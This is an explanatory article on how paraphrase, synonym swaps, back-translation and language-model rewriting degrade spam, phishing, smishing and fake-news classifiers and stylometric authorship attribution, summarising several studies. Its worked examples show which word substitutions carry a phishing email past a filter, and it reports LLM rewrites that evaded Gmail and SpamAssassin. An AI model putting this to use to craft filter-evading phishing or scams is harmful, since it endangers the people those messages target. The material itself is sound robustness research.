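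A linear classifier scores a text as s = b + Σ wx, where x is a term's value, w is its weight and b is a constant called the bias. Logistic regression, a common linear classifier, turns the score into a probability with p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). It normally flags a text when p exceeds 0.5, meaning s is above 0.

Suppose a phishing filter has a bias of −1.5, and an email contains three words with positive weights. To keep the arithmetic simple, every word that occurs has the value 1 and the rest of the email has no weight. The numbers are invented:

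| Original word | Weight | Synonym | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| verify | 1.2 | confirm | 0.3 |
| suspended | 0.9 | paused | 0.1 |
| immediately | 1.1 | promptly | 0 |

The original email scores 1.2 + 0.9 + 1.1 − 1.5 = 1.7, which gives a probability of 0.85. With all three synonyms, the score falls to 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 − 1.5 = −1.1 and the probability to 0.25, so the filter lets the email through even though its request hasn't changed.

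No single swap would have been enough, because any one leaves the score at 0.6 or higher. Any two bring it to zero or below.

A word can have a weight of zero because it is equally common in phishing and legitimate mail, or because it never occurred in the training emails. The score is the same either way, so a linear classifier cannot treat an unfamiliar word as suspicious. If an email contained only unfamiliar words, its score would equal the bias. This filter would give it a phishing probability of 0.18 and pass it, while a filter with a positive bias would flag it, regardless of its content.

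### Why longer n-grams break sooner

If each word survives a rewrite with probability p, independently of its neighbors, an n-gram survives with probability pⁿ. Assuming p = 0.79, 79% of single words, 62% of bigrams and 49% of trigrams survive.

Changes in real rewrites aren't randomly placed, and their placement affects how many n-grams survive. If 21 words of a 100-word text are changed in a block at the end, 78 of the 99 bigrams and 77 of the 98 trigrams remain intact, so they survive at almost the same rate as single words. If the same 21 changes are spread evenly, each one breaks two bigrams and three trigrams, and only 58% of the bigrams and 36% of the trigrams survive. Synonym substitution is probably closer to the even spread, while cutting or rewriting one paragraph is closer to the block. The formula also doesn't count n-grams lost when word order changes.

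Longer n-grams are still useful because "click here" is a more specific sign than "click", so developers often combine unigrams and bigrams. When a paraphrase replaces one word of a heavily weighted bigram, the classifier usually hasn't learned the new bigram, which then adds nothing to the score, but the unchanged word still counts as a unigram.

### What limits the damage

Texts usually contain several cues for the same label, and a rewrite has to remove enough of them to change the classifier's decision. Suppose the email in the example also contained "password", a word with a weight of 1.2 that the phisher can hardly avoid. The three swaps would then lower the score only to 0.1, and the filter would still flag the email.

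The programmer Paul Graham, in *So Far, So Good*, made this point about early spam filters. He thought that rewriting spam in less typical language was the evasion most likely to work, but he asked how anyone could sell mortgages without words like "refinance", "lenders" and "mortgage". His filter gave these words spam probabilities of 0.9612, 0.9862 and 0.9995. Converted to naive Bayes weights with log [p / (1 − p)], they come to about 3.2, 4.3 and 7.6. A spammer who replaces "refinance" and "lenders" but keeps "mortgage" has removed only half of this evidence. (A detector of machine-written text that counts word n-grams has less protection of this kind, since its label doesn't depend on the topic.)

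Graham added that a euphemism works only if earlier mortgage spammers haven't already used it. The same limit applies to any synonym that occurs in the training data. If the developer retrains the invented filter on phishing emails that contain "confirm", "paused" and "promptly", the weights of those words might rise to 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7. The reworded email would then score 0.7, a probability of 0.67. Retraining would also move ordinary emails that contain those words closer to the threshold.

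A classifier's score on text repeated from its training data is a poor guide to its performance on unfamiliar text, even if it uses sentence embeddings instead of word features. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) assigned purchase descriptions to categories and reported separate scores for texts that repeated a training text and for new texts. In four comparisons, TF-IDF models scored 13 to 24 points lower on the new texts, and models using sentence embeddings scored 10 to 20 points lower. These gaps overstate the effect of paraphrase alone, because new purchases differ from old ones in more than wording.

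Commercial and open-source filters often have evidence besides words, and this also limits what synonyms can achieve. Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues, in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*, took 100 spam messages from May 2007 and replaced suspicious words with WordNet synonyms. To find the suspicious words, they trained their own copy of the open-source filter SpamAssassin on about 30,000 emails. They then tested the altered messages on SpamAssassin, on another open-source filter called DSPAM, and on Gmail. The ranges cover three versions of the attack:

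| Filter | Originals missed | Reworded messages missed |
|---|---|---|
| DSPAM | 25 | 46–54 |
| SpamAssassin | 25 | 30–32 |
| Gmail | 15 | 21–23 |

Assuming each filter still missed the messages it had missed before, the highest attack success rate was 39% for DSPAM and about 9% for the other two, which relied much less on word statistics. The attack also weakened SpamAssassin's word statistics. In a version that also used some look-alike letters, the share of messages with the highest possible word-based score fell from 30% to 2%. But SpamAssassin adds up points from many checks, and a single link to a known spam site could put a message over the threshold without any points from its words.

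The attack worked on DSPAM even though the word probabilities came from SpamAssassin, presumably because filters trained on similar spam learn similar weights. Karlberger and colleagues found that, on average, about 80 of the 100 most frequent words in one month's spam were also in another month's top 100. An attacker can therefore guess which words to avoid without knowing the target's weights.

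### Phishing emails: TF-IDF against DistilBERT

The filters in these early tests differed in many ways besides their features. *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (2026) reports a more controlled comparison. Ahmed and Pourmoafi compared logistic regression on TF-IDF features with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They combined six public collections into a corpus of 82,255 emails, 52% of them phishing, and set aside a fifth for testing. The TF-IDF model used the top 20,000 unigrams and bigrams. They trained DistilBERT on 50,000 of the 65,804 training emails because the hardware couldn't handle more.

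Both models were then tested on two sets of emails from an earlier study by Gholampour and Verma. One contains 5,000 computer-generated phishing emails. The other contains 275 emails (163 phishing and 112 legitimate) that Gholampour and Verma altered with TextFooler and three other programs that swap words or characters.

| Test set | Emails | TF-IDF accuracy | DistilBERT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
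| Held-out emails from the six collections | 16,451 | 98.59% | 99.04% |
| Computer-generated phishing | 5,000 | 85.04% | 88.98% |
| Altered emails | 275 | 64.00% | 63.64% |

Both models lost about 35 percentage points on the altered emails, and they ended up one email apart. Most of the errors were false alarms:

| Error | TF-IDF, held-out | TF-IDF, altered | DistilBERT, held-out | DistilBERT, altered |
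|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing missed | 1.3% | 12.9% (21 of 163) | 1.2% | 9.2% (15 of 163) |
| Legitimate mail flagged | 1.6% | 69.6% (78 of 112) | 0.7% | 75.9% (85 of 112) |

Legitimate emails account for 78 of the TF-IDF model's 99 errors and 85 of DistilBERT's 100. Phishers have no reason to reword other people's legitimate emails and usually cannot, so the share of phishing emails missed is a better measure of what they gain from rewording. That share rose about tenfold for TF-IDF and somewhat less for DistilBERT. This is a serious loss, but both models still caught roughly nine out of ten altered phishing emails.

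With only 275 emails, the accuracy figures are imprecise. An accuracy of 64% has a 95% confidence interval of 58.3% to 69.7% (1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 275), or about 5.7 points either way). Flagging every email as phishing would have been right for 163 of the 275, or 59.3%, which is within that interval. Both models did little to separate phishing from legitimate mail on this test set.

In a paired comparison, both models were right on 151 emails and both wrong on 75. TF-IDF alone was wrong on 24, and DistilBERT alone on 25. McNemar's statistic is (25 − 24)² / 49 = 0.02, well below the 3.84 needed for a significant difference. This doesn't prove that the models are equally robust, because the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is about 0.4 ± 5 points, so either model could be several points more accurate. The gap in missed phishing, 21 emails against 15, might also be chance. Ahmed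 and Pourmoafi don't break down the paired errors by class, so readers can't run McNemar's test on the phishing emails alone.

Ahmed and Pourmoafi also used explanation tools to estimate how much each word contributed to a decision. For TF-IDF, the words that contributed most included "click", "account", "http" and "thanks". For DistilBERT, the top features were more scattered and included names. The two lists did not overlap, and Ahmed and Pourmoafi conclude that the attacks damaged both kinds of evidence at once.

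Ahmed and Pourmoafi never scored the 275 emails in their original form, so the drop of 35 points reflects both the attack and the move to a new collection. The training emails include messages from the energy company Enron and a linguistics mailing list, and a model can learn to recognize such mail by its subjects and names. Legitimate mail from elsewhere lacks those words, which could explain many of the false alarms even without an attack. The shared errors fit this explanation but don't prove it. If the models had made their errors independently, both would have been wrong on about 36 emails (99 × 100 / 275), half the actual number.

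Ahmed and Pourmoafi suggest combining the two models because their errors only partly overlap. But even a perfect rule for choosing between the models' answers would get only 200 of the 275 emails right (73%), because both models misclassify the other 75.

### Text messages in two languages

*Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues, 2026) found a large gap between word-based models and transformers in a test on smishing, or phishing by text message. The test used 27,037 messages in English and Swahili, of which only 356 were malicious. In the mixed-language attack, Google's Gemini model replaced key phrases in a message with their translations into the other language. Many people in East Africa mix the two languages in ordinary messages, so the result looks natural.

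Two of the models, a random forest and XGBoost, combined many decision trees that used TF-IDF features. A third was a neural network (CNN+BiLSTM) that represented whole words as learned vectors, and mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa are transformers trained on text in many languages. The table shows how much of its clean F1 each model lost at three strengths of the attack:

| Model | Clean F1 | Loss, low | Loss, medium | Loss, high |
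|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, TF-IDF | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| XGBoost, TF-IDF | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CNN+BiLSTM | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| mBERT | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

TF-IDF treats a word and its translation as unrelated features. If an English word is replaced with a Swahili translation that was rare in malicious training messages, the classifier loses the English word's weight and gains almost none from the Swahili word. The multilingual transformers tend to represent translations similarly, so the substitution affects them much less.

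The random forest lost nearly three times as much as XGBoost, although both used the same kind of features. Chiuseni and colleagues think XGBoost spread its decisions over more words, which would be another case of redundant cues. A developer can't predict the size of the loss just from knowing that a classifier uses TF-IDF. Neither model was linear, so these figures don't show how logistic regression would have done on the same messages.

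The test set contained only about 71 malicious messages, so a handful of errors could account for a gap as small as the one between mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa. The random forest's collapse is far too large to explain this way. Chiuseni and colleagues support the general contrast with a significance test (p = 0.0024), but the test treats 15 combinations of model and attack as independent observations. All 15 depend on the same few malicious messages, so the true uncertainty is larger than the p-value suggests.

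The attacks also differed between models. Gemini altered messages without any information about the classifier when attacking the TF-IDF models and the CNN+BiLSTM. When attacking the transformers, it altered only the 3, 6 or 10 tokens with the highest attention weights, which are numbers inside a transformer that roughly indicate which tokens influenced its output. Chiuseni and colleagues chose targeted attacks for the transformers because untargeted ones had lowered their F1 by less than 3% at every strength. That untargeted result, from preliminary experiments, is the closest to a like-for-like comparison, and it agrees in direction with the table. The paper doesn't state how many words the strongest untargeted attack replaced, so the word-based models may still have faced heavier edits than the transformers.

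### Why the two studies disagree

Ahmed and Pourmoafi found no advantage for a transformer, while Chiuseni and colleagues found a very large one. The type of attack probably explains much of the difference. Translating words tests an ability that mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa gain from their multilingual training. The version of DistilBERT that Ahmed and Pourmoafi used was trained on English text and would not have this advantage on Swahili. TextFooler and similar attack programs work well against transformers such as BERT.

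The two studies' scores also reflect different errors. Accuracy in the phishing study depends mostly on how often the models flagged legitimate mail from a new source. In the smishing study, the training and test messages came from the same corpus, and malicious messages are so rare there that the F1 scores depend heavily on how many of them each model caught. In the phishing study, too, DistilBERT missed fewer malicious messages than TF-IDF, but the difference is small and uncertain.

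Message length may also matter, because a long email has more cues left after translation than a text message does. A text message contains only a few cues, so changing several words can remove most of them.

Neither study tested back-translation or paraphrases of whole texts. Ahmed and Pourmoafi's altered emails contain word and character swaps, and the mixed-language messages keep their original sentence structure. The results therefore don't cover rewrites that also change the grammar and the order of the parts.

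### Paraphrasing whole texts

Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, did paraphrase whole texts. They had GPT, Llama and an older paraphrasing model called Pegasus reword both real and fake news about COVID-19, and tested 17 detectors on the results. These are the F1 scores of six:

| Detector | Original | GPT | Llama | Pegasus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, TF-IDF | 0.913 | 0.899 | 0.890 | 0.863 |
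| Support vector machine, TF-IDF | 0.921 | 0.908 | 0.896 | 0.864 |
| Random forest, TF-IDF | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.871 | 0.851 |
| Decision tree, TF-IDF | 0.846 | 0.806 | 0.785 | 0.786 |
| Logistic regression, word vectors | 0.868 | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.837 |
| BERT | 0.930 | 0.922 | 0.902 | 0.877 |

Paraphrasing caused small losses, and TF-IDF with logistic regression lost about as much as BERT. Pegasus did the most damage, reducing F1 by 5.5% for logistic regression and 5.7% for BERT. Its paraphrases were also much less similar to the originals than those of GPT and Llama, according to an automatic measure, so part of this loss may reflect changed meaning. The single decision tree lost more than the random forest under all three paraphrasers. A tree classifies a text by a series of tests on individual words, so one missing word can lead to a different branch, while a forest reduces this effect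 by averaging over many trees.

Das and Dodge don't make clear whether they trained the detectors only on original texts or also on paraphrases. If they included paraphrases, the small losses would be weak evidence of robustness to unfamiliar wording. They repeated the test on LIAR, a collection of short statements by politicians, each given one of six labels from "true" to "pants on fire". The detectors scored so low on the originals (mostly between 0.17 and 0.26) that the changes after paraphrase are hard to interpret.

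Larger losses appear when the rewrite is meant to remove suspicious language. Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Next-Generation Phishing*, had GPT-4o rewrite phishing emails, once from an instruction alone and once with three sample rewrites as a guide. The published tables seem to have swapped the columns for phishing and legitimate mail, since the phishing counts stay constant although only the phishing emails changed. Read the other way round, they give these numbers of phishing emails caught out of 600:

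| Filter | Original | Rewritten from instruction | Rewritten with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, TF-IDF | 567 | 518 | 418 |
| Support vector machine, TF-IDF | 555 | 533 | 421 |
| Logistic regression, TF-IDF | 569 | 515 | 460 |
| Gmail | 589 | 559 | 483 |

Logistic regression missed 19% of the phishing emails it had caught before the sample rewrites, naive Bayes missed 26%, and Gmail's filter missed 18%. The rewrites went beyond paraphrase, because they also removed the urgency and sums of money common in phishing emails.

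A calculation shows why such rewrites can do much more damage than the news paraphrases. Suppose the words in an email contribute 7 points of evidence for phishing and 5 points against it, and the bias is zero. The score is 2. If a paraphrase removes a random 21% of the evidence, the score falls to 0.79 × 7 − 0.79 × 5 = 1.6 on average, and the label stays the same. If a rewrite removes the same 2.5 points only from the words that suggest phishing, the score falls to −0.5 and the label changes.

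Afane and colleagues also trained the three TF-IDF models on emails rewritten by language models. They reported that accuracy on rewritten phishing rose by 10% to 13%, with the support vector machine reaching 94.4%. This supports the point about synonyms seen in training, at least for rewrites produced in a similar way.

Josten and Weis (2024) report the most alarming figure for a spam filter in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*. After GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote spam to sound less aggressive and less like spam, SpamAssassin let through 101 of 137 messages (74%). Replacing individual suspicious words got none of 189 messages through. But Josten and Weis had removed most of the header lines, which record technical details such as a message's route. Without them, SpamAssassin caught only 189 of 2,091 spam messages even before rewriting,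 and the 137 rewritten messages came from those 189. When the messages kept their headers, only 9% of the rewrites got through. The paper also reports no training of SpamAssassin's word statistics, so the result may reflect the filter's fixed rules more than learned word weights.

*An Empirical Analysis of SMS Scam Detection Systems* (2022) tested many models against paraphrase and other attacks. Models that used word embeddings held up comparatively well, and deep models generally lost less accuracy than simpler ones. Altered spacing did more damage than paraphrase or any other attack.

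Direct tests of back-translation on word n-gram classifiers for spam, hate speech or news are hard to find. *Machine Translation for Accessible Multi-Language Text Analysis* (2023) back-translated texts in 17 languages and found that the median accuracy of sentiment classification fell by less than 1%. Groups of texts on the same topic also remained recognizable after machine translation. Back-translation doesn't target the words with the highest weights, so its effect on a TF-IDF classifier is probably closer to that of the news paraphrases than that of the phishing rewrites.

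## Style features and the recognition of authors

Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, is best known for its use in working out who wrote an anonymous or disputed text, such as the 12 Federalist Papers whose authorship historians long argued about. A stylometric classifier compares the text with samples of each candidate's known writing and picks the candidate whose habits match best. In experiments so far, translating a text into another language and back has removed only some of these habits, though the two best-documented early tests probably understated how much it removes.

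### How style identifies an author

Most style features are frequencies. If one writer uses "of" for 3% of her words and another for 4%, they would use it about 15 and 20 times in a 500-word text. Chance typically moves the first count by about 4 either way (√(500 × 0.03 × 0.97) = 3.8), so a gap of 5 is weak evidence of different authors. In 6,500 words the expected counts are 195 and 260, and the first typically varies by only about 14. A classifier therefore needs either a lot of text or a lot of features that each add a little evidence.

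*Adversarial Stylometry* (Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, 2012) used a set of 557 features called Writeprints-Static. It contains the frequencies of 403 function words and counts of letters, digits, punctuation marks, parts of speech, and common pairs and triples of letters. The letter pairs and triples reflect word endings and spelling habits, but also some of the topic, because a text about banks often contains "ank". A smaller set of nine features covers sentence length, syllables per word, readability and similar measures.

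The effects of a rewrite on these features follow largely from how the rewrite works:

| Feature | Synonym swap | Paraphrase | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function words | Mostly unchanged | Change with the grammar | Shift towards the system's habits |
| Character n-grams | Change in the swapped words | Change widely | Change in part, since many words come back |
| Punctuation | Unchanged | Depends on the rewriter | Partly standardized |
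| Sentence length | Almost unchanged | Changes if sentences merge or split | Usually similar |

Brennan and colleagues give an example from Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road*. "They passed through the city at noon of the day following" became "They crossed the city at noon the following day" after translation into German and back. The translation dropped "through", "of" and the old-fashioned word order, but kept "they", "at" and both uses of "the". A synonym swap, such as replacing "city" with "town", would have altered the style less, because it changes a few letter n-grams and no other feature in the table.

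### The original proposal

The idea of hiding an author by translation goes back at least to *Can Pseudonymity Really Guarantee Privacy?* (2000), in which Rao and Rohatgi tried to show that function words alone can link two pseudonyms of the same person. They split each frequent contributor's postings to an internet newsgroup on cryptography into an earlier and a later half, and treated the halves as two pseudonyms. They then converted each pseudonym's function-word frequencies into a point in space, using principal component analysis to remove the correlations between words. They counted two pseudonyms as the same person if each was the other's nearest neighbor.

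With more than 10,000 words per pseudonym, the method matched 34 of 42 split writers in a pool of 126 pseudonyms and made one false match. A random guess would pick the right partner once in 125 tries. With a minimum of 5,000 words, it matched 40 of 68, and results at about 6,500 words were almost as good as at 10,000. Genre also mattered a good deal, as preliminary attempts to link newsgroup postings to the same people's formal technical documents went poorly.

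Rao and Rohatgi list translating a text into another language and back among the possible countermeasures near the end of their paper, and call the idea "somewhat facetious". They didn't test it, but they thought it might destroy the function-word frequencies and would also change the meaning considerably, given the translation systems of the time. They expected an author's characteristic ideas to survive it.

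### The first experiments

Brennan and colleagues tested whether people could fool classifiers that identify authors by their style. They asked 45 people for about 6,500 words of existing writing each, plus two new passages of about 500 words. In one passage, the participants tried to hide their style (obfuscation), and in the other they imitated the novelist Cormac McCarthy. On the obfuscated passages, two of the three classifiers were about as accurate as random guessing, while a support vector machine with the Writeprints-Static features was somewhat more accurate. Many participants had tried to hide their style by writing shorter sentences with plainer words. Depending on the classifier, the imitations were mistaken for McCarthy's work up to 67% of the time.

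For machine translation, Brennan and colleagues used a smaller collection with 12 authors, so guessing would be right about 8% of the time. These are the accuracies with Google Translate:

| Classifier | Original | Via German | Via Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym choice | 84.5% | 80.5% | 84.8% |
| Support vector machine, nine features | 65.1% | 50.1% | 46.0% |
| Neural network, nine features | 65.9% | 58.7% | 44.4% |

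The synonym method gives a shared word more weight the more synonyms it has, because the writer chose it over more alternatives. It ignores the 319 most common words, so it is closer to the word features of the previous section than to function-word counts. Translating the text through both languages reduced the method's accuracy to 75%. Brennan and colleagues concluded that translation did not hide authors reliably and often garbled the text.

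Caliskan and Greenstadt (2012), in *Translate once, translate twice, translate thrice and attribute*, reported even higher accuracy with a larger feature set. They had 126 documents of about 500 words by 13 authors, which puts chance at 7.7%. Their features included words, function words, word lengths and letter n-grams:

| Route from English and back | Bing | Google |
|---|---|---|
| No translation | 97.6% | 97.6% |
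| German | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| Japanese | 100.0% | 89.7% |
| Japanese, then German | 77.8% | 87.3% |

Each type of feature did little better than chance on its own, so the result depended on combining them. Letter triples, words and letter pairs helped most in identifying the author after translation. Function words helped less, and punctuation did not help.

*On the Influence of Machine Translation on Language Origin Obfuscation* (2021) cites this work as evidence that repeated translation doesn't hide an author, and says accuracy was over 90% after two or three translations. The average was 91.5%, but accuracy was not above 90% for the texts that went through both languages.

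A more serious problem is that neither study mentions removing a passage from the training data before testing the classifier on its translation. Both describe training the classifiers on the authors' original English writing and testing them on translations of passages from the same collection. The classifier may therefore have recognized the passage, with its topic and names, rather than the author's style. This would explain why some translations scored higher than untranslated text, as with Bing's Japanese route (100% against 97.6%).

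A smaller test by Caliskan and Greenstadt better isolates the effect of style. Four Dutch authors had written essays on the same six topics, so the classifier couldn't identify them by topic. After one-way translation into English, it identified the author 60% to 75% of the time, depending on the translation system, against a chance level of 25%. Caliskan and Greenstadt also attribute the lower accuracy to the varying lengths of the essays.

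### Human rewriters and shared tasks

The participants in these experiments wrote new passages rather than rewording existing ones. Almishari and colleagues tested rewording more directly in 2014 by paying people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rewrite texts. According to *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks*, a 2023 survey, back-translation fooled a style classifier less than the human rewrites did. Its output was generally readable, and the workers could improve it further. The translation systems were statistical, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

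In 2016, the PAN series of shared tasks on text forensics set out to compare automatic methods of hiding a text's author. Its organizers, Potthast, Hagen and Stein, judged a program by whether it hides the author, whether it keeps the meaning, and whether the result reads like ordinary text. These aims conflict because a program has to change a lot to remove the author's style, which tends to damage the meaning. The organizers found that software could not easily judge whether a text read naturally, and that people still had to check the meaning. Gröndahl and Asokan reviewed the field in *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) and found no automatic method that reliably hid the author while keeping the meaning.

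### A test with a control group

Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, repeated the work of Brennan and colleagues with new participants and fixed its main weakness. The original study had compared disguised passages with ordinary writing on other subjects, so the change of topic could have caused part of the drop in accuracy. In the new study, all participants described their neighborhood and were randomly assigned to obfuscate their style, imitate McCarthy or write normally.

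Accuracy was much lower when the topic changed. On the original 45-author data, a support vector machine with Writeprints-Static features correctly attributed 82% of held-out samples among 40 candidates. In the new study, the same kind of classifier correctly attributed only 37% of the undisguised essays, even though there were just 10 candidates. The two groups of writers differed, but the size of the gap suggests that much of these classifiers' apparent skill comes from topics that recur in an author's samples.

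Wang and colleagues also sent the 21 undisguised essays through Google Translate, which by then used a neural network. These essays were not in the training data, so the classifier could not match a translation to its original:

| Text | 10 candidates | 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 36.6% | 30.2% |
| Via German and Japanese | 28.9% | 23.6% |
| Via German | 26.5% | 22.6% |
| Via Japanese | 23.6% | 19.6% |
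| Imitation | 21.5% | not tested |
| Obfuscation | 14.0% | 4.3% |
| *Random guess* | *10.0%* | *5.0%* |

With 10 candidate authors, the classifier beat guessing by 26.6 percentage points on the original texts and by 13.6 points after translation into Japanese and back. Translation therefore removed about half of its advantage, but an investigator using the classifier on the translated texts would still be right more than twice as often as by guessing.

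But the study has only 21 writers, so the drop from 30.2% to 19.6% with 20 candidates corresponds to about two of them. Wang and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for every comparison, but they calculated them over 1,000 random sets of candidates drawn from the same few people. There are only 21 ways to choose 20 writers out of 21, so most of these sets are repeats. The differences between the translation routes amount to one writer or less, which is too little to conclude that translating through one language hides style better than translating through two.

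Some personal habits also survived translation in the essays. One participant's misspelling "optomistic" was unchanged after translation into German and back. Rao and Rohatgi had found three newsgroup members who could each be identified by one or two misspellings, one of them by "naiive". Short, simple sentences sometimes came back word for word too. But translation can also replace several small habits at once, as when "However, nowadays, a lot of people just use apps" became "But today, many people use apps".

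### Accuracy below chance

Accuracy on the obfuscated essays was 4.3%, compared with 5% for guessing. A difference that small is most likely noise, but a larger shortfall needs an explanation, especially with only two classes.

Some classifiers predict an author's gender rather than identity, and Wang and colleagues cite two studies in which neural back-translation made such traits harder to guess. Suppose back-translation lowers a gender classifier's accuracy from 82% to 43%. If half the texts are by women, the classifier now does worse than random guessing, which would be right about 50% of the time. There are at least three possible reasons for this.

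An accuracy of 43% on 100 texts may be due to chance, since its 95% interval is roughly 33% to 53%, which includes 50%. On 1,000 texts the interval is 40% to 46%, and chance is no longer a good explanation.

The classes may also be unequal in size. If women wrote 57% of the test texts and translation causes the classifier to label every text as male, its accuracy will be exactly 43%. Its labels then carry no information about gender, although 43% looks worse than random guessing.

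If the two classes are equal in size and the sample is large, an accuracy of 43% means that translation has moved women's texts towards the features the classifier learned from men's, or the reverse. The texts still carry information about gender, because anyone who knew about this reversal could swap the two answers and be right 57% of the time. For privacy, 50% is therefore a better result than 43%. With 20 candidate authors, swapping doesn't work, because ruling out one answer leaves 19 others.

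### Rewriting by language models

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, tested classical style features and learned style embeddings on the same rewritten texts. A style embedding is like a sentence embedding, but it is trained to place texts by the same author, or in the same style, close together. Nobody chooses its features by hand, so it can pick up habits that a list of function words would miss.

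The texts were posts from two collections of student discussions and from the question site Stack Exchange. One language model summarized each post in bullet points, and another turned it into an outline with blanks in place of the academic content. A third model used the summary and outline to rewrite the post in a style typical of a group of similar writers. Three programs then tried to identify the authors. One was a logistic regression on function words, character n-grams, punctuation and sentence length. The other two used learned embeddings, including LUAR, which was trained to recognize authors across documents.

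Each program ranked all the candidates, and Li and colleagues scored it by the mean reciprocal rank of the true author. If the true author ranks 1st for one post, 4th for another and 20th for a third, the score is (1 + 1/4 + 1/20) / 3 = 0.43. Dividing this score by the one expected from random ranking gives a ratio, where 1 means the program does no better than chance.

Rewriting lowered this ratio for all three programs on all three collections. LUAR, the strongest on the original posts, lost the most. This doesn't mean learned embeddings are less robust than classical features, because a program that starts with a higher ratio can lose more. If one program falls from 40 times chance to 20 and another from 8 to 5, the first has lost more but still identifies authors far better.

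This system tries to preserve the style of a group while hiding the individual, so it doesn't test the strongest possible disguise. On posts from one university, a plain paraphrasing method hid authors better than this system did but moved further from the students' style. In one example, it added capital letters and made a casual post formal. In a separate test, 67% of human judgments rated the style-preserving rewrites as sounding closer to the original author than the plain paraphrases. A rewrite can apparently keep a recognizable tone and still lose some of the evidence a classifier uses.

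Copying another person's style is harder than hiding one's own. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reports that a language model asked to imitate an author doesn't fool programs that check whether two texts share an author. This is compatible with the results of Li and colleagues, since a rewrite can stop resembling its author's writing without resembling anyone else's in particular. It is not well established how much embeddings still register an author's style after such rewriting. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) examines this on literary texts and notes that little earlier work had done so.

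### Do better translation systems preserve more style?

A better translation system could either preserve or remove more of an author's style. It makes fewer errors and follows the original more closely, so it may return more sentences unchanged. But a fluent system also tends to replace the unusual choices that identify a writer with the most common phrasing. Older statistical systems, which assembled translations from short phrases, could return an odd word intact because they had no good alternative for it, while scrambling the grammar around it.

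The available results weakly suggest that newer translation systems hide a writer's identity better. Back-translation reduced the accuracy of Brennan and colleagues' nine-feature support vector machine by 29% via Japanese and 23% via German, in relative terms. In the later test by Wang and colleagues, the relative reductions were 36% and 28%. But the two tests used different features and writers, and the older test's training data probably included the source passages, which alone could account for the difference.

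*Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* also describes a 2022 study by Altakrori and colleagues, who used a multilingual neural system for back-translation. Back-translation hid authors better than two leading heuristic methods, which search for a rewrite that disguises the author, and it kept more of the content. It also spread the classifier's scores more evenly over the candidates, which suggests that the text had become more neutral rather than just closer to another author's style. This would help innocent candidates, since an investigator would have less reason to accuse any one of them. A fair comparison of old and new systems would require testing them on the same essays with the same classifier.

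Translated texts share certain features whatever the quality of the translation, according to *Human Raters Cannot Distinguish English Translations from Original English Texts* (Wein, 2023). Classifiers detect these features with high accuracy, even though people cannot.

### Whether a rewritten text has a second author

Caliskan and Greenstadt call the translation system an "extra author" because it leaves a style that a classifier can recognize. Their classifier could tell Google's translations from Bing's 91% of the time for texts translated through German and 99% of the time for Japanese, compared with 50% for guessing. Function words were among the best features for identifying the system but were much less useful for identifying the human author, which fits the idea that the system had replaced many of the author's function words with its own.

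When Caliskan and Greenstadt removed function words from the features, the classifier became worse at identifying the human author of a translated text, which suggests that the machine translator had not replaced all of the author's function words. A translated text can carry evidence of both the human author and the translator, even in the same type of feature.

Paraphrase by a person affects how experimenters should count errors, because most authorship classifiers have to name someone from a fixed list. If a paid worker rewrites an essay and isn't on the list, the classifier can't name the person who chose most of the words, so the experimenter records either an error or a correct answer reached by luck. Adding the rewriter to the list would show whether the rewrite only removed evidence of the original author or also added evidence of the rewriter.

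The correct answer again depends on the labelling convention. An employer looking for the source of a leak wants to find the person who supplied the information, and translation doesn't change who that is. A teacher who wants to know who wrote the sentences of an essay has much more reason to count a second author if a language model rebuilt the text from bullet points than if somebody swapped a few synonyms.

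An investigator may not know that a second author exists. Gröndahl and Asokan found that researchers had recognized texts disguised by particular methods, but had tried only a few. They doubted that anyone could build a general detector of disguised style, because different methods leave different traces.

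## Named entities

Translation software replaces many of a writer's function words but is usually meant to keep names unchanged. A classifier that relies on names should therefore lose less evidence when somebody rewords a text. This only helps if the names predict the right label, and in news collections the same name can predict "real" in one year and "fake" in the next.

### How names become features

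A named entity recognizer finds the names in a text and gives each one a type. From "Tim Cook told Reuters that Apple would appeal", a classifier can use the three names themselves or only the number of each type (one person and two organizations). It can also link each name to an entry in a knowledge base such as Wikidata, so that "Apple" and "Apple Inc." count as the same feature and Tim Cook can be represented by his job.

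A rewrite can break some of these features and leave others intact:

| Change | Exact name | Knowledge-base entry | Number of each type |
|---|---|---|---|
| "United States" becomes "U.S." | Lost | Kept if the linker knows the short form | Unchanged |
| "Kevin" becomes "Carlos" | Lost | Lost | Unchanged |
| "Deutsche Bank" becomes "a large bank" | Lost | Lost | One organization fewer |
| A repeated name becomes "she" | Kept | Kept | One person fewer |
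| The recognizer takes a surname for a chemical | Kept, with the wrong type | Probably lost | Wrong |

Changing alphabets can also break a match. "Meyer" has to be respelled in Cyrillic when a text is translated into Ukrainian, and it may come back as "Mayer".

### Stability and relevance

A name is stable if the rewrite keeps it in a form the classifier still recognizes, and relevant if it is evidence for the label. A name can have either property without the other.

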